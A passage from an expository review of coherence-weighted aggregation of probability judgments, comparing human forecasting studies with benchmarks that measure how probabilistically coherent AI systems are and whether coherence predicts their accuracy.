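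The result makes sense because spacing makes it harder to be coherent mainly for people who are guessing. A student who knows the answer will say the same thing an hour later without having to remember any earlier rating, while a student who is guessing has probably forgotten the earlier number and is unlikely to make a new guess that fits it.

Spacing out the questions can make coherence a better sign of knowledge without making anyone more knowledgeable. As an invented example, suppose 20% of a group know the answer and are always coherent. If the questions come together and 60% of the others are also coherent, only 29% of the coherent people know the answer. If spacing cuts that 60% to 20%, the share rises to 56%.

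The two conditions were separate experiments with about 30 students each, so some of the difference could come from the students rather than the spacing. The explanation also predicts that the weights should have less effect where coherence is easy, but so far that prediction rests mainly on this comparison.

### Coherent people who didn't know

The weights also reward people who are coherent for the wrong reasons.

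Some people answer 50% to everything they are unsure about, and psychologists call the resulting cluster of answers the "fifty-fifty blip". These answers satisfy the complement law, which is why Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they left that law out of the weights. The answers violate the additivity law, with an incoherence score of 0.29, and at β = 10 the exponential function gives a person who answers this way only 6% of full weight. Analysts in Mandel and colleagues' study who answered this way would have received a similar penalty, because four answers of 50% add up to 2, which gives a score of 0.5 and a weight of 8% at the study's setting of β = 5.

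Checking answers against Bayes' theorem does not detect people who answer 50% to everything. If every probability in the turtle puzzle is 0.5, the answers are perfectly coherent, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Collins and colleagues found four participants who had answered 50% for every estimate. These participants presumably gave 50% even for the figures they had been told, since 50% would contradict almost any other figures. Their answers were coherent but had an average error of about 0.25.

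Four of the 2,858 participants always answered 50%, and they were enough to affect the results. Among participants who received the species shares and the gene frequencies, groups of 100 did noticeably worse than groups of 25 under strong weighting. The larger groups had slightly more cases with an error below 0.05, but a bigger increase in cases with an error between 0.20 and 0.25, the error a group gets when it follows someone who always says 50%. If about one person in 350 answers this way, a random group of 25 has a 7% chance of including one, and a group of 100 has a 25% chance.

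A person who always says 50% can dominate a group when the weighting is strong. Suppose the other 99 members each have an incoherence score of 0.05. At β = 100, the exponential function gives each of them less than 1% of full weight, and the person who always says 50% gets 60% of the total weight. At β = 10, that person gets under 2%. This helps explain why the best result on the turtle puzzle came at β = 10.

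Coherence weighting has more trouble with people who are confident but wrong. A student who is certain that Buzz Aldrin was first on the moon is as coherent as one who is certain it was Armstrong, and gets the same weight whichever law is used to score them. Spacing out the questions doesn't help either, because people can repeat a confident mistake as easily as a fact.

In the trivia data, the coherent and certain students were usually right, so stronger weighting reduced the average error. But it also slightly reduced the share of simulated groups that beat equal weighting, because a few groups followed a confident student who was wrong. An organiser with one chance at an important question might reasonably accept a smaller average gain to lower the risk of following someone confident but wrong. Similarly, Collins and colleagues recommend the exponential function partly because it allows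 milder weights than the others.

Collins and colleagues also suggest excluding people who give the same answer throughout, though they doubt that this will be enough. They have more confidence in asking questions in a way that keeps people from giving coherent answers out of unthinking habit. Asking the same question twice might also help, since someone who is guessing may give a different number the second time, but a confident, mistaken person would still pass.

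### Is the coherent person a better judge in general?

All the large gains so far came from weighting people's answers by their coherence on the same questions. To rank people, an organiser would need a person's coherence on some questions to predict their accuracy on others.

Collins and colleagues tested weights based on each student's average incoherence over the other 59 topics. With grouped questions, the weights produced almost no reliable reduction in error. With spaced questions, they reduced error reliably at some group sizes between 5 and 20 members but not at others. The weighted average still beat the equal-weighted one more often than chance in most settings, by small amounts. The researchers conclude that someone who uses weights from other questions has little to gain but also little to lose.

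Other-question weights did better on the turtle puzzle, though still much less well than same-question weights. The "other questions" there were the other half of the same puzzle. The researchers weighted people's estimates of how common a gene form was by their coherence on the conditional probabilities, and vice versa. Anyone who understands Bayes' theorem will do well on both halves, so this shows that skill carries over between two steps of one calculation. It is little evidence on whether skill would carry over to an unrelated subject.

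The two routes explain the pattern. Someone skilled at a calculation should show that skill on every problem of that kind, whereas knowing about the moon landing is little evidence that someone knows the capital of Australia. Collins and colleagues suggest that other-question coherence might work better within a single topic, but they did not test this. They also suggest looking at how much a person's coherence varies, because someone who is coherent on only some questions may be an expert on that kind of question, and an average score hides that.

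Wright and colleagues (1994) had already concluded that how coherent a person is might not predict how accurate they are, and two studies from the late 1980s had also found no consistent relationship between the two. Collins and colleagues make two objections to this work.

One explanation is that the studies were too small. A study needs about 85 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and the earlier experiments fell short of that.

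The other is that they measured accuracy and coherence differently. They squared each accuracy error before averaging, so overestimates and underestimates both counted, but they averaged coherence errors with their signs, so the errors could cancel. Suppose a person's probabilities for one pair of opposites add up to 1.2, and for another pair to 0.8. The average violation is zero, so the person looks perfectly coherent despite being incoherent both times. This could easily hide a real correlation between coherence and accuracy.

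Both objections are good reasons not to treat the early results as proof that there is no link. But they don't show that there is one, and the trivia sample is also small, at 58 students. Wright and colleagues' conclusion was about differences between people, and on that narrower point the newer findings for other-question weights are fairly close to theirs. The strong results since then are mostly about whether a particular answer deserves trust.

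The best support for a general link between coherence and accuracy comes from people whose accuracy was already known. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave laboratory tests of coherence to superforecasters, less accurate forecasters and undergraduates with no forecasting experience. The superforecasters did as well as the others or better, so very accurate people tend to be at least as coherent as everyone else, even on tasks unrelated to their forecasts. Ranking judges requires more than this, because if most ordinary forecasters are also fairly coherent, a high coherence score would do little to single out the superforecasters.

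### What the human evidence supports

The evidence supports coherence weighting in a fairly specific case, where a group of people answer the same question honestly but vary in coherence. Each person also answers a few related questions, and the organiser gives more weight on the original question to those whose answers fit together. Collins and colleagues found little benefit beyond about ten judges, and larger groups are more likely to include someone who is coherent by habit. They also point out that much of the gain comes from leaving out incoherent people. Simply averaging the coherent judges might therefore do nearly as well, though nobody had tested this when they wrote.

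Coherence weighting works only if judges differ in coherence, since equal scores produce equal weights. It also matters why they differ, which in the trivia experiments was partly that some people knew more of the answers than others. If everyone had been taught to check their sums, the remaining differences might have reflected care with arithmetic instead. None of these studies tested whether the weights still worked after people were trained to be coherent. The weaker results with grouped questions suggest they would work less well, because grouping also made it easier for people to be coherent without knowing the answers.

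None of the studies included people who wanted to mislead the organiser. The nearest case is *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, in which Miller, Wang and colleagues analysed a survey of more than 19,000 people. Supporters of each candidate gave that candidate higher chances, but their biases largely cancelled out, and the group's forecasts were highly accurate. The biases cancelled because there were partisans on both sides. Checking coherence would not have exposed the partisans, since a voter who overrates one candidate and underrates the other by the same amount still gives probabilities that add up to 1.

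## Are capable AI systems already too coherent to tell apart?

If two judges have incoherence scores of 0.01 and 0.20, coherence weighting with the exponential function at β = 10 gives the first judge 87% of the total weight. If the scores are 0.01 and 0.02, the first judge gets 52%, so the panel's answer is close to a plain average.

The best AI systems of 2026 are often too coherent to tell apart when a question supplies every number they need. Differences reappear when the systems must make their own estimates from verbal evidence or the news. The size of these differences also depends heavily on how the question is asked.

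### Earlier systems made human-like errors

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. For 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics, they asked the models for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other. They combined the answers into sums that equal zero for any coherent judge, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B).

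As with people, the more the added terms outnumbered the subtracted ones, the further the systems' sums were from zero. Shading every answer toward 50% would produce this pattern. If a judge moves each probability a tenth of the way toward 50%, each answer becomes 0.9 times the original plus 0.05. The extra 0.05s cancel in a sum with two added and two subtracted terms, but they leave 0.05 when there is one more added term than subtracted, and 0.10 when there are two more. Zhu and Griffiths prefer an explanation of this kind, though they grant that a rival account based on random noise predicts the same broad pattern.

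In both families, the larger systems were more coherent on average, but none was fully coherent. If that trend continued, the most capable systems would all have near-zero incoherence, and coherence would no longer distinguish them.

### Simple checks leave little to measure

On some checks, capable AI systems are already too coherent to tell apart. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested whether AI forecasters gave compatible probabilities to outcomes that exclude each other, such as different teams winning, and to outcomes where one implies the other, such as Bitcoin ending the year above $220,000 and above $200,000. Most of the systems had excellent results on both.

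*OptimismBench* (2026) found something similar for the rule that "A and B" can't be more likely than A. In English, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the rule in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never broke it, so this check can't rank those three against each other.

A check that systems often fail may not separate them either. The same benchmark includes a "dose-response" test, in which a probability should move in one direction as a quantity in the question changes. All five systems reversed direction in 28% to 33% of cases. With 96 test items, a gap of five percentage points could easily be due to chance. The language of the question mattered more than the choice of system did in English. In Japanese, the reversal rate was 28% for Haiku, 39% for Sonnet and 47% for Gemini.

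Systems can also pass a coherence check for trivial reasons. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) asked the reasoning model Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking to rate its confidence in its own answers, and nearly all the ratings were extreme. On questions that need two steps, the ratings came within 0.06 of satisfying the product rule on average, because 1 × 1 = 1. But when the model produced several different answers to one question, it often rated each one nearly certain, and the sum of the ratings differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

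Measuring confidence instead by how many of 16 attempts at a question agreed raised the average deviation from the product rule to 0.26. On 31% of questions, the model's confidence in the full two-step question was higher than in its second step alone, which is impossible for a coherent judge because getting the whole question right requires getting the second step right.

Some coherence laws are almost impossible to break. If three statements each have a probability of 0.6, the lower limit on the probability that all three are true is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 − 2, or −0.2, so every answer passes. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) applies 50 laws to 21 small open models, and this limit was zero or below in 84% of its tests of that law. The models return probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of text. Their overall coherence scores still ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100, mostly because of harder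 laws. The probabilities for a question and its negation added up to within 0.05 of 1 in 42% of cases when the negation was worded naturally, but in only 7% when it began "Is it false that the answer to the following question is yes?"

A program that ignored the question and gave every possible answer the same probability would have ranked first, with a score of 89.4. So a test can separate the real systems quite well and still rank an uninformative judge first.

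### Betting against fifteen systems

The clearest evidence that AI systems still differ widely comes from Andrews and Sarkar. Their arbitrage profit, counted per dollar staked, has this formula:

profit(p) = max over bets b, of [ min over outcomes j, of Σᵢ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the system's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the stake on that event, which is negative for a bet against it. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, so the expression in round brackets is the gain or loss on a one-dollar ticket. The minimum is the bettor's result in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the best such result over all allowed bets. Without the limit on the total stake, the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet.

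A linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints, solves this exactly. For the stock-return example with probabilities of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, the best bets put a third of a dollar on each of the two neighbouring ranges and a third against the combined range. The payouts cancel in every outcome, so the bettor keeps the difference in price, 0.0334 / 3, or about 0.011. The tester need not choose which laws to check, because the best bets exploit whichever ones the answers break.

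The events concerned 100 pairs of a stock and a date between August and December 2025. Each system saw the stock's last 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and forecast the next day's return. Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation above and below it. They asked, in separate sessions, about each of the 14 events that can be formed by combining these ranges and are neither impossible nor certain.

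The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a difference of about a hundredfold. The Brier scores of the 15 systems all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. Of the 105 possible pairs of systems, 101 differed in profit by more than sampling error could explain, but only 32 differed in Brier score. On this test, coherence was much better than accuracy at telling the systems apart. (The two rankings broadly agreed.)

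The most coherent system, GPT-OSS-120B, was neither the newest nor the most capable. It came out in August 2025 and had a lower average profit than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The researchers had chosen it for their detailed experiments because it seemed especially coherent in early tests on other data, so they partly expected this result. The result still suggests that coherence doesn't consistently increase with general capability.

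Some of the newer systems' coherence may come from memorization. Several had training data from after the test dates, so they might have seen the actual returns. Andrews and Sarkar note that a system that had memorized the outcomes would have a profit of zero.

The weights may vary little among the leaders despite the hundredfold range. For a set of 14 events, the incoherence score ι is between 1 and 3.7 times the profit. A judge with GPT-OSS-120B's average profit would therefore keep at least 92% of full weight at β = 10, and a judge with double that profit would keep at least 85%. Mistral Small 3.2 would keep at most 14%. The exponential function would mainly lower the weights of the least coherent systems, which a panel's organiser might have left out anyway.

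### Reasoning about a hidden fact

In October 2026, Potash tested newer systems on harder questions, which require the system to infer something the records don't state directly. In one, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the records show how each source has done in the past. The system has to judge whether one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful.

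Given these records, the correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The law of total probability combines these into 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The residual is the gap in log-odds between the system's direct answer, X, and the figure that its own component answers imply, D:

residual = log(X / (1 − X)) − log(D / (1 − D))

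If a system got all the components right but gave 0.35 as its direct answer, its residual would be about 0.20. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% counts about as much as going from 33% to 50%. For probabilities near 50%, each 0.1 of residual is roughly 2.5 percentage points.

Potash's three wordings of the same question show whether a residual comes from the phrasing. Residuals of +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, for example, would average zero and look like noise. Residuals of +0.4, +0.3 and +0.5 would stay near 0.4 however the question is worded, which would look like a real contradiction in the system's judgments.

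The calculation has three steps:

1. Measure how much the three residuals for each question vary, and average this variance over the questions. This gives the noise variance, σ².
2. Average the three residuals for each question, square the result, and average the squares over the questions.
3. Subtract σ²/3, because averaging three wordings removes only two thirds of the noise variance. The square root of what remains is the persistent residual, or zero if nothing remains.

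The correction can be large. Rewording noise for GLM 5.3 was 0.53, so its three-wording averages would typically be off by about 0.31 even if its underlying judgments were perfectly coherent.

| System | Average gap, percentage points | Residual on the hardest questions | Rewording noise | Persistent residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
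| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

(The last three columns are in log-odds.)

The two best systems were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, with medians of 0.3 and 0.5 points. Potash found no statistically significant difference between them. Of the 21 pairs of systems, 9 differed clearly under a stricter test than the one Andrews and Sarkar used.

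The systems' average residuals were much further apart on harder questions. When the records stated every number and the question was a short calculation, every system's average residual was at most 0.055, and on a fault-diagnosis problem of this kind it was at most 0.006. The hardest questions described the evidence only in words, such as "most sources are careful", and asked about a claim made up of several smaller claims. On these, the averages ran from 0.16 to 0.80, and the seven systems were fairly easy to rank.

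Verbal evidence alone did not restore the spread between systems. On fault-diagnosis problems that gave the evidence in words, six of the seven systems had residuals between 0.04 and 0.11. Some systems had trouble with long chains of claims even when every number was supplied. On those chains, the residual was 0.01 for GPT-6.1 Sol but 0.38 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) also found that fully specified problems are becoming easy for AI systems. Without extended reasoning, the systems tested generally broke Bayes' rule when updating on new evidence. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities when a formula was available, and came close on harder problems when they could run code. But more reasoning doesn't always mean more coherence. In Potash's test, the two most coherent systems used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens (the pieces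 of text a model processes) per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 and came third.

### Forecasts of real events

Real forecasting is harder because the system has to find the evidence as well as weigh it. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and about 1,600 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark. For each question, another AI system wrote related ones: the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of increasingly broad claims. GPT-5.1 answered every question separately.

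Its answers were far from coherent. For an event and its opposite, the average squared difference between their sum and 1 was 0.047, a typical error of about 0.22, as when an event gets 0.60 and its opposite gets 0.62. At β = 10, an error this large on a question would leave the system with about a fifth of full weight. For the sets of alternatives, the squared error was 0.224, a typical error of 0.47.

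Separate searches probably explain part of this, since the system may find different articles for an event and its opposite. Errors on opposites were larger for questions from prediction markets than for questions from statistical datasets (0.077 against 0.016), but errors on sets of alternatives were smaller (0.120 against 0.328). The experiment used a single forecaster, so it can't show how much systems differ, but it does show that a capable system can still be quite incoherent.

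### The way of asking changes the score

Andrews and Sarkar repeated their test on GPT-OSS-120B with many variations. Adding events that linked two stocks, such as both falling on the same day, raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than doubling it. Profit can rise just because there are more events to bet on, so they also compared sets with the same number of events. Sets with an extra logical link between the events had higher profits, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days. Forecasts for a single day two, five or ten years ahead had profits of 0.007 to 0.008, three to four times the profit for next-day forecasts.

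Irrelevant remarks had the largest effects, in some cases raising incoherence about tenfold. The largest came from a user's note that their "gut says the probability is around 70%", and the second largest from a note expressing optimism. Even a mention of having had coffee that morning made a significant difference. A relevant news headline also made the system much less coherent.

Showing GPT-OSS-120B how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent, but telling it to count those frequencies itself made it much less coherent. A likely reason is that it had to count again in every session and did not always get the same totals.

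Putting an event and its opposite in one query reduced the profit, but pairing events with weaker logical connections increased it. Putting all 14 events in one query reduced the profit to about what rounding would produce.

This resembles the finding that people's coherence was a weaker sign of knowledge when questions were grouped rather than spaced. An AI system that sees all 14 events can be coherent even more easily, because it can adjust every number before giving any of them. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) similarly argues that if a prompt lists all the candidate answers together, an AI system can be coherent through simple arithmetic, so a tester can no longer learn anything from its coherence.

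But spacing works somewhat differently for the two kinds of judge. It exposes students who have forgotten an earlier guess, whereas GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeats its answer to the same question, so most of its contradictions are between answers to different questions. Separate sessions are also a more demanding standard. Filbry and colleagues say they test whether answers from independent conversations could all come from one set of beliefs, while a single conversation tests only whether a system can stay consistent within it. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) notes that the laws of probability alone don't force answers from separate calls to agree. Andrews and Sarkar chose separate sessions because that is how questions from different users arrive.

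Grouping can also make answers less faithful to the evidence. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) asked AI systems to predict the values of an unknown function from a few observations, either one point at a time or all in one answer. The values predicted together were more consistent with one another but less faithful to the observations, because each value depended on the ones the system had already written.

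Whether grouping related questions helps depends on the type of system. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 short classification problems with three possible labels each. Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average, whether the researchers sent ten related questions in separate requests or together. Feng similarly found that the answers of 19 of 21 models of this type did not change with the other questions in the request. Grouping can't help such models correct their sums, so separate sessions may be unnecessary for them.

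The method of extracting a probability matters too. Li and colleagues also tested the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B in two ways. Its average miss was 0.293 when they used the probability it assigned to "yes" as its next word, but 0.122 when they asked it to write down a probability. On average, the two probabilities added up to less than 1 with the first method and more than 1 with the second.

The ranking of Qwen against Jev also depends on how misses are measured. With written probabilities, Qwen's errors were rarer but larger. Its average miss was about twice Jev's, but it missed by more than 0.1 in only 12% of cases, compared with 19% for Jev.

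The main gap in the evidence for ranking AI judges is that nobody has shown that the order stays the same when the questions are asked differently. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge this limitation in their own ranking, since they tried the variations on only one of the 15 systems. Checks on scoring choices are more reassuring. Potash's order barely changed under different ways of treating extreme probabilities, and Feng's ranking from a tenth of the tests almost matched the full ranking. But these checks reused the same answers or the same kind of test, and neither involved a different prompt.

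A rough ranking would probably still hold. If irrelevant remarks raised GPT-OSS-120B's profit tenfold, to about 0.02, it would still be a tenth of Mistral Small 3.2's. The order of systems with closer profits is much less certain.

### What remains after rounding and noise

Rounding limits how small a difference anyone can measure. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding alone could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. GPT-OSS-120B's average profit was about 40 times that. With answers in whole percentages, rounding could produce a profit of up to 0.005, more than twice GPT-OSS-120B's average. Many systems also tend to give round numbers. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote its probabilities, 70% of the answers were either 0.05 or 0.95.

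Noise explains only some of the remaining incoherence. Jev's answers varied slightly when Li and colleagues repeated a request, and a coherent system with the same variation would miss by about 0.013. Jev's actual miss was five times larger. Averaging five answers from GPT-OSS-120B reduced its profit only modestly. For the GPT-5.1 forecaster, averaging ten runs removed 42% of the error on opposites and sets of alternatives and 53% of the error on chains of claims, so much of the incoherence remained.

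In Potash's test, GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 had persistent residuals clearly above zero, while the other three of the seven systems did not. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.00, with an uncertainty range up to 0.14, so it could be perfectly coherent once noise is removed. The estimates come from only 83 comparisons, and most of the ranges are too wide to rank the systems.

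These gaps would make only a modest difference to a panel. With each system's average gap in percentage points as its ι, the exponential function with β = 10 would give weights of 0.86 to GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.83 to Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.81 to DeepSeek V4-Pro, against 0.54 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The rank function with β = 1 would give Opus half the weight of GPT-6.1 Sol, even though Potash found no significant difference between them. When judges are this close, a function that uses only their order can turn noise into large differences in weight.

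## Is the more coherent AI system also the more accurate one?

More coherent AI systems are usually also more accurate when the systems being compared differ widely in ability. The link is much weaker among systems of similar ability, and in some comparisons it disappears. This matters because people choosing an AI judge have usually ruled out the weak systems.

Most of the studies below give each system one coherence score and one accuracy score, then correlate the two. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship, and a negative value means that the more coherent systems tend to be less accurate. A rank correlation uses only the systems' order on each score.

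### Ten checks on forecasters from 2024

Paleka and colleagues built forecasters from eight 2024 models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 questions that an AI system wrote from news articles. The outcomes could not have been in the models' training data, because all the events happened after that data ended.

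For each of ten laws, an AI system turned these questions into sets whose answers the law links, such as "A", "B given A" and "A and B". Most forecasters answered 500 sets per law, with a separate query for each question. Incoherence was common. In 58% of cases on the platform questions, o1-mini's answers about an event and its opposite contradicted each other at least as badly as 0.5 and 0.6 do.

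The table shows the correlation between forecasters' violations of each law and their Brier scores. A positive number means the more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. In each cell, the first figure uses the arbitrage measure and the second uses the frequentist measure.

| Law | Platform questions | News questions | Does a constant 50% pass? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product rule | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 | No |
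| Product rule for three events | 0.78, 0.71 | 0.75, 0.69 | No |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.77 | No |
| Bounds on "A and B" | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.54, 0.71 | Yes |
| If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.21, 0.30 | Yes |
| Same answer after rewording | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.24 | Yes |
| Complements | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 | Yes |
| Total probability | 0.20, 0.77 | −0.11, 0.06 | Yes |
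| P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.02, 0.06 | Yes |
| Bounds on "A or B" | 0.14, 0.24 | −0.24, −0.31 | Yes |
| All ten combined | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 | |

The last column probably explains much of the pattern. On the news questions, the three laws that always answering 50% would break have an average correlation of 0.70 by the arbitrage measure, and the other seven average 0.03. On the platform questions, the averages are 0.63 and 0.41.

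Hedging could produce this. A check that the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1 can favour a forecaster that answers 50% when unsure over a better-informed one whose answers don't quite add up. A check of the product rule detects the hedging.

This can't be the whole explanation. A constant 50% passes the bounds on both "A and B" and "A or B", but on the news questions the "A and B" check was informative and the "A or B" check was not. Conditional questions may also be good tests because they are hard. A system has to work out how one event would change the chances of another, and stronger systems should do this better.

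The figure of 0.92 is the largest of the 40 for individual laws, so luck has probably inflated it. But the product rule has a correlation of at least 0.69 in all four columns, so it looks like the best single check for ranking forecasters.

### Newer systems

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger link among 15 newer systems. The rank correlation between arbitrage profit and Brier score was 0.91 on the systems' stock-return forecasts. Even with so few systems, the 95% range is roughly 0.75 to 0.97.

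Coherence and accuracy are linked partly by arithmetic, because incoherence is itself a kind of error. Mistral Small 3.2 had an average profit of 0.199, which by the error inequality adds at least 0.003 to its Brier score. That is at least 15% of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst Brier scores in the study.

Daily stock returns also favour coherent forecasters because they are close to unpredictable, especially when the system doesn't know which company it is looking at. A forecaster can do little better than give each range of returns a sensible probability, based on the last 60 days, and add the probabilities correctly. The task therefore resembles the turtle puzzle, in which people who followed the laws of probability got the right answer almost automatically. The link between coherence and accuracy may be weaker for elections or wars.

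Some systems may also have memorized the outcomes, which would make them both more accurate and more coherent and so strengthen the correlation. A system as inaccurate as the worst one could match the accuracy of the best by recalling about 9% of the outcomes. But memory can't explain the whole correlation, because the most coherent system, GPT-OSS-120B, was released before the test period.

Potash avoided this problem by inventing the facts, so every question had an exact correct probability. The table shows each system's average residual (the gap between its direct answer and the answer its own components imply) and the average distance of its direct answer from the correct probability, both in log-odds.

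| System | Average residual | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Potash doesn't report a correlation between coherence and accuracy, but ranking the systems by each gives a rank correlation of 0.85. In 17 of the 20 pairs of systems with different residuals, the more coherent system was also the more accurate. Using the persistent residual, which removes noise from rewording, lowers the correlation to 0.68. With only seven systems, a rank correlation needs to be about 0.79 to be unlikely by chance.

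The coherence score can miss large differences in accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same residuals, but Gemini's error is almost twice as large. Some of the error may come from how the systems interpret words. When the evidence says that a symptom "usually" appears, the correct answer depends on a hidden number, and a system that reads "usually" as a different number will be wrong but can still be perfectly coherent.

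### Small models that return probabilities

Feng's JevBench has the largest set of AI systems scored for both accuracy and coherence under a broad range of probability laws. Its 21 models, which have between 48 million and 9.7 billion parameters, answer questions about short business texts, such as whether a customer is asking for a refund. Feng also scored their accuracy on 1,938 questions with known answers.

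More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.64. But the three most accurate models, OneJev-4B, Jebadiah 9B and Bespoke-Nimble-9B, ranked tenth, seventh and fifteenth for coherence. A program that gave every answer the same probability was more coherent than all 21 models, and it was right 39.8% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve.

That program scores so well because of how JevBench combines its laws. The overall score is the average of the scores on five groups of laws. Four groups test only whether answers stay the same, keep their order or keep their proportions when the question changes. Equal probabilities always do, so the program scores 100 on each of these groups. It scores 47.1 on the fifth, which tests whether probabilities add up. For example, if a question has four options, the program gives each one 25%. When two of them merge,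 the merged option should get 50%, but the program gives each of the three options a third.

The group that the uninformative program fails also best predicts accuracy. The correlations below come from ranking the models in Feng's published results, which include a score for each group. "Decoders" are the 14 models built on the kind of network used in chatbots.

| Group of laws | Score of the uninformative program | Correlation with accuracy, 21 models | Correlation with accuracy, 14 decoders |
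| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities add up | 47.1 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Same question in another form | 100 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Logical order, such as "A and B" no likelier than A | 100 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Changes to the list of options | 100 | 0.05 | −0.32 |
| Overall score | 89.4 | 0.64 | 0.27 |

(The table leaves out the fifth group, which tests whether other questions in the same request affect an answer, because 19 of the 21 models had a perfect score.)

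This agrees with the results for the 2024 forecasters, where the most informative laws were mostly those that an uninformative judge breaks. The comparison was made after the fact and covers a few groups, and the logical-order laws did almost as well among the decoders. Still, a tester who wants to use coherence as evidence of accuracy should probably give most weight to laws about adding and multiplying probabilities.

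The overall score is also easy to raise without improving the model. Feng points out that flattening a model's probabilities moves its coherence score toward 89.4 without changing its most probable answer, so its accuracy stays the same. The Brier score would get worse if the flattening went too far, but calculating it requires the correct answers.

### Judges that give verdicts

*Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj, 2025) tests whether a model's behaviour when judging which of two answers is better can predict that model's own Elo rating. An Elo rating measures how often people prefer a model's answers. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote, and a model gains points when it wins.

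They had 24 models judge 2,800 pairs of answers, which came from 140 matchups between 35 models. Each matchup had the same number of contests in each order, so a judge could not look consistent just by preferring whichever answer came first. If a judge prefers one model in a share p of a matchup's contests, its consistency score for that matchup is:

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

An even split scores 0, a 75% preference scores 0.25, and always choosing the same model scores 1. The judge's overall score is the average over all matchups.

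The correlation between this score and the judge's own Elo rating was 0.91. The judges' scores predicted their ratings to within 35 points on average, over a range of about 300 points. The ten most uneven matchups alone gave a correlation of 0.88, because only good judges can reliably tell a strong model from a weak one.

However, this evidence differs from that of the forecasting studies. A judge can be coherent without preferring the same model every time, since the weaker of two models sometimes gives the better answer. The score measures how sharply a judge distinguishes between models, and a consistent bias can raise it. An Elo rating doesn't measure whether the judge's verdicts are correct either. The study shows that generally capable models make more decisive judges, but it doesn't test whether decisive judges are more accurate.

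### When the link reverses

Weak systems can be consistent because they ignore the question. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. They measured how often a model chose the same answer for every version of a question.

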